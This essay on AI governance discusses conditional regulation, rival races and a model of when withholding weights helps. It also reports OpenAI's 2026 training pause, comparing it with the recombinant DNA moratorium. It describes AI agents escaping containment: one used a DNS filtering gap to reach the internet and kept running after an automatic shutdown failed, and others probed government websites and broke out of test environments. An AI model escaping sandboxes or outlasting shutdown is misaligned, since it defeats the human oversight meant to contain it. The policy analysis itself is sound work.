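An institution that misjudges exponential growth may also miss the moment to regulate. Winter and Bullock give two examples to show that institutions respond badly to such growth. They recall that in early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, and that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade.

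Suppose a danger doubles every six months, and the evidence convinces a government once the danger reaches a quarter of the unacceptable level. The government then has a year to act. A prepared agency that can respond in nine months will be in time, but one that needs three years will not. If the evidence becomes convincing only at half of the unacceptable level, the government has six months, and even the prepared agency will be three months late. Preparing to respond faster may not help the government recognize the danger sooner.

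People may also disagree about the same evidence. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation imperative. The companies that regulation would affect have an interest in prolonging the disagreement.

As one remedy, Winter and Bullock suggest that governments pass rules that take effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, a law might require approval for new releases once a model scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. Legislators would then debate the threshold in advance, when less depends on it. But SB 1047 shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated.

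While the evidence remains unclear, radical optionality lets companies keep deploying, whereas the moving cap lets them expand only as far as the regulator's present knowledge supports. Letting deployment continue, like waiting to legislate as Rinehart proposes, is safer for a chatbot on a company's servers than for a release that nobody can withdraw. Winter and Bullock mention that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Restraint in that case depended on the company, because by their account releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal despite the possible harm.

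### If rivals go ahead

The most common practical objection to any of these rules is that a company or country that holds back will be overtaken. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-run risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

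In the running example, this objection holds only if a rival's system would be worse for society than the planner's. Waiting for certain research was worth 7.2, and deploying irreversibly now was worth 3.8. Suppose that if the planner waits, there is an even chance that a rival will immediately release a system that is just as good for society and that nobody can withdraw. Waiting is then worth the average of 7.2 and 3.8, or 5.5, which is still more than deploying now is worth. Even if the rival were certain to go ahead, waiting would be worth 3.8, the same as deploying.

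The objection succeeds if the rival's system is more dangerous. With a 0.25 probability of harm instead of 0.2, the rival's release would be worth 0 to society, and waiting would be worth 3.6, slightly less than deploying. But this assumes that launching first would keep the rival's system out of use. If people would use both systems anyway, launching first would not protect anyone. The calculation also measures the benefit to society as a whole, so a company that loses its customers or a government that loses a military lead may weigh the options differently.

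Rivals could instead agree to slow down together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for leading developers to act collectively, with governments changing the developers' incentives and helping to monitor them. OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals. Condon reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers in the same week that Trump ruled out brakes on AI.

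### When withholding a model helps

The benefit of withholding a model depends on who else can get a similar one, and how soon. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that has already built a system with both helpful and dangerous uses. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies may still steal them, copy the system's behaviour or use a foreign alternative. Network defenders may have fewer ways to get a similar system, so withholding could delay them more than the attackers.

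Commey's baseline figures are assumptions. Adversaries take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−rt)

where r is the rate at which it finds one, 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders. After one year, an adversary has a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore adds more to the defenders' abilities.

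Other rates reverse the result. If adversaries would take five years on average to obtain the capability on their own and defenders eight months, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' abilities as to the defenders' after one year. Withholding also works well against opportunists, such as petty criminals and novices, who have almost no other way to obtain the capability. The case for restricting a model that might help a novice make a pathogen is therefore much stronger than the case for restricting one that only a well-funded state would misuse and could soon build for itself.

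A developer can also give defenders a head start and publish the weights later. This works only if the defenders finish installing their protection before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate p, adversaries find substitutes at rate s, and the head start lasts T years, the chance of success is

p/(p + s) × (1 − e^(−(p + s)T))

At Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average. A six-month head start then has a 60 per cent chance of success, and a head start of 1.72 years has a 72 per cent chance. If defenders need two years and adversaries only three months, a one-year head start has an 11 per cent chance of success, and even an unlimited one would do little better. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window" in cybersecurity. By this formula, the window's value depends on how quickly organisations repair their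 systems, and a long delay does little for those that repair them slowly.

Under Commey's baseline assumptions, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards is the best of the four policies he compares. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum set in the calculation. He also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, then again with a wider range for each assumption.

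| Policy | Best in main set of cases | Best in wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the developer | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Head start for defenders, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, since they change considerably with the ranges Commey chose and nobody has measured most of the quantities. Comparisons within the main set are more informative. Keeping access under the developer's control is best in 25.3 per cent of cases when adversaries find substitutes slowly and 12.9 per cent when they find them quickly. It is best in 38.2 per cent when opportunistic misuse is high and 2.5 per cent when it is low. In these cases, the number of opportunists who would be newly equipped by publication matters more than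 how soon a powerful rival catches up.

Commey's model leaves out learning, so it may undervalue a delay during which researchers find a harm or build a safeguard. It also leaves out races in which one developer's restraint leads another to speed up. It does show that "others will have it anyway" is an incomplete argument unless someone specifies who the others are and when they will have it.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

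Anyone who defends a delay as a chance to learn should be able to say what people learned during it. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models between 20 September and 1 October 2026. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the pause applied to training and testing, while ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal. It therefore slowed development rather than deployment.

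On 20 September an AI agent practising search tasks with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, in which the company admits it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI had also assumed in the safety case that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

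The monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI first halted that training run, then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. This was its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the attack on Hugging Face had proved insufficient.

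OpenAI blocked the gap at two separate layers and decided never to restart the affected run. By November, it was training its models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

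The pause was well suited to learning whether the barrier had holes, which is a narrow question. Engineers can search for holes within days, especially with help from AI agents, so the detection probability may have been high. Pausing was also useful apart from the research, because any model left running behind a barrier with unknown holes might have escaped in the meantime.

Eleven days was far too short to answer the harder question of why the agent tried to escape. According to the Chinese report, OpenAI's training already penalised such escapes. The company planned to add further measures to the replacement run, but it will learn whether they change what a model tries to do only as training proceeds. The upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack failed, which is also a reason for caution about the new ones, because it shows that engineers can close the holes they know about and still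 leave others.

Outsiders can verify little of this. They can read OpenAI's documents and see that its products stayed online, but they can't tell from either whether training stopped, which tests the company ran or how its systems performed. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the company itself judged when to resume. It published its fuller account of the new containment on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended, so the public could not examine it before training resumed.

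Outsiders sometimes notice when an AI agent leaves traces on other organisations' computers. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. A test that a company runs or skips on its own computers leaves no such trace. An independent auditor with access to the company's computing records could check whether the company had paused and whether it had met its conditions for ending the pause.

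OpenAI has moved some way towards conditions that others could check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of this type. It says it is still working towards full safety cases like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

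Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, because nobody knew how dangerous the resulting bacteria would be. These experiments included giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses that might cause cancer.

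By most accounts, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive easily outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976.

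The moratorium produced little direct evidence about the danger. Its main achievement was a plan for doing the research safely, and much of the evidence came from later experiments. In 1979, for instance, researchers who had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria reported that the DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. Around the same time, the National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines. In effect, the biologists had adopted a limit that was strict at first and loosened as results came in.

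Like the biologists' moratorium, OpenAI's pause led to better containment before anyone understood the underlying danger. But the moratorium covered a whole field for seven months, while OpenAI's pause covered one company for eleven days. According to the Chinese report, its rival Anthropic had also cut back, suspending non-essential training and moving about 150 engineers to security and reliability work after its own models broke out of test environments. The two companies acted separately, and neither had asked the other's permission to resume.

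Enforcement was also easier in the 1970s. Universities did much of the research with public grants, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its money. Biologists also had to publish their methods to get credit for their results, which made it hard to hide a forbidden experiment. AI companies pay for their own research and keep much of it secret, so a similar agreement among them would need another way to detect and penalise a breach.
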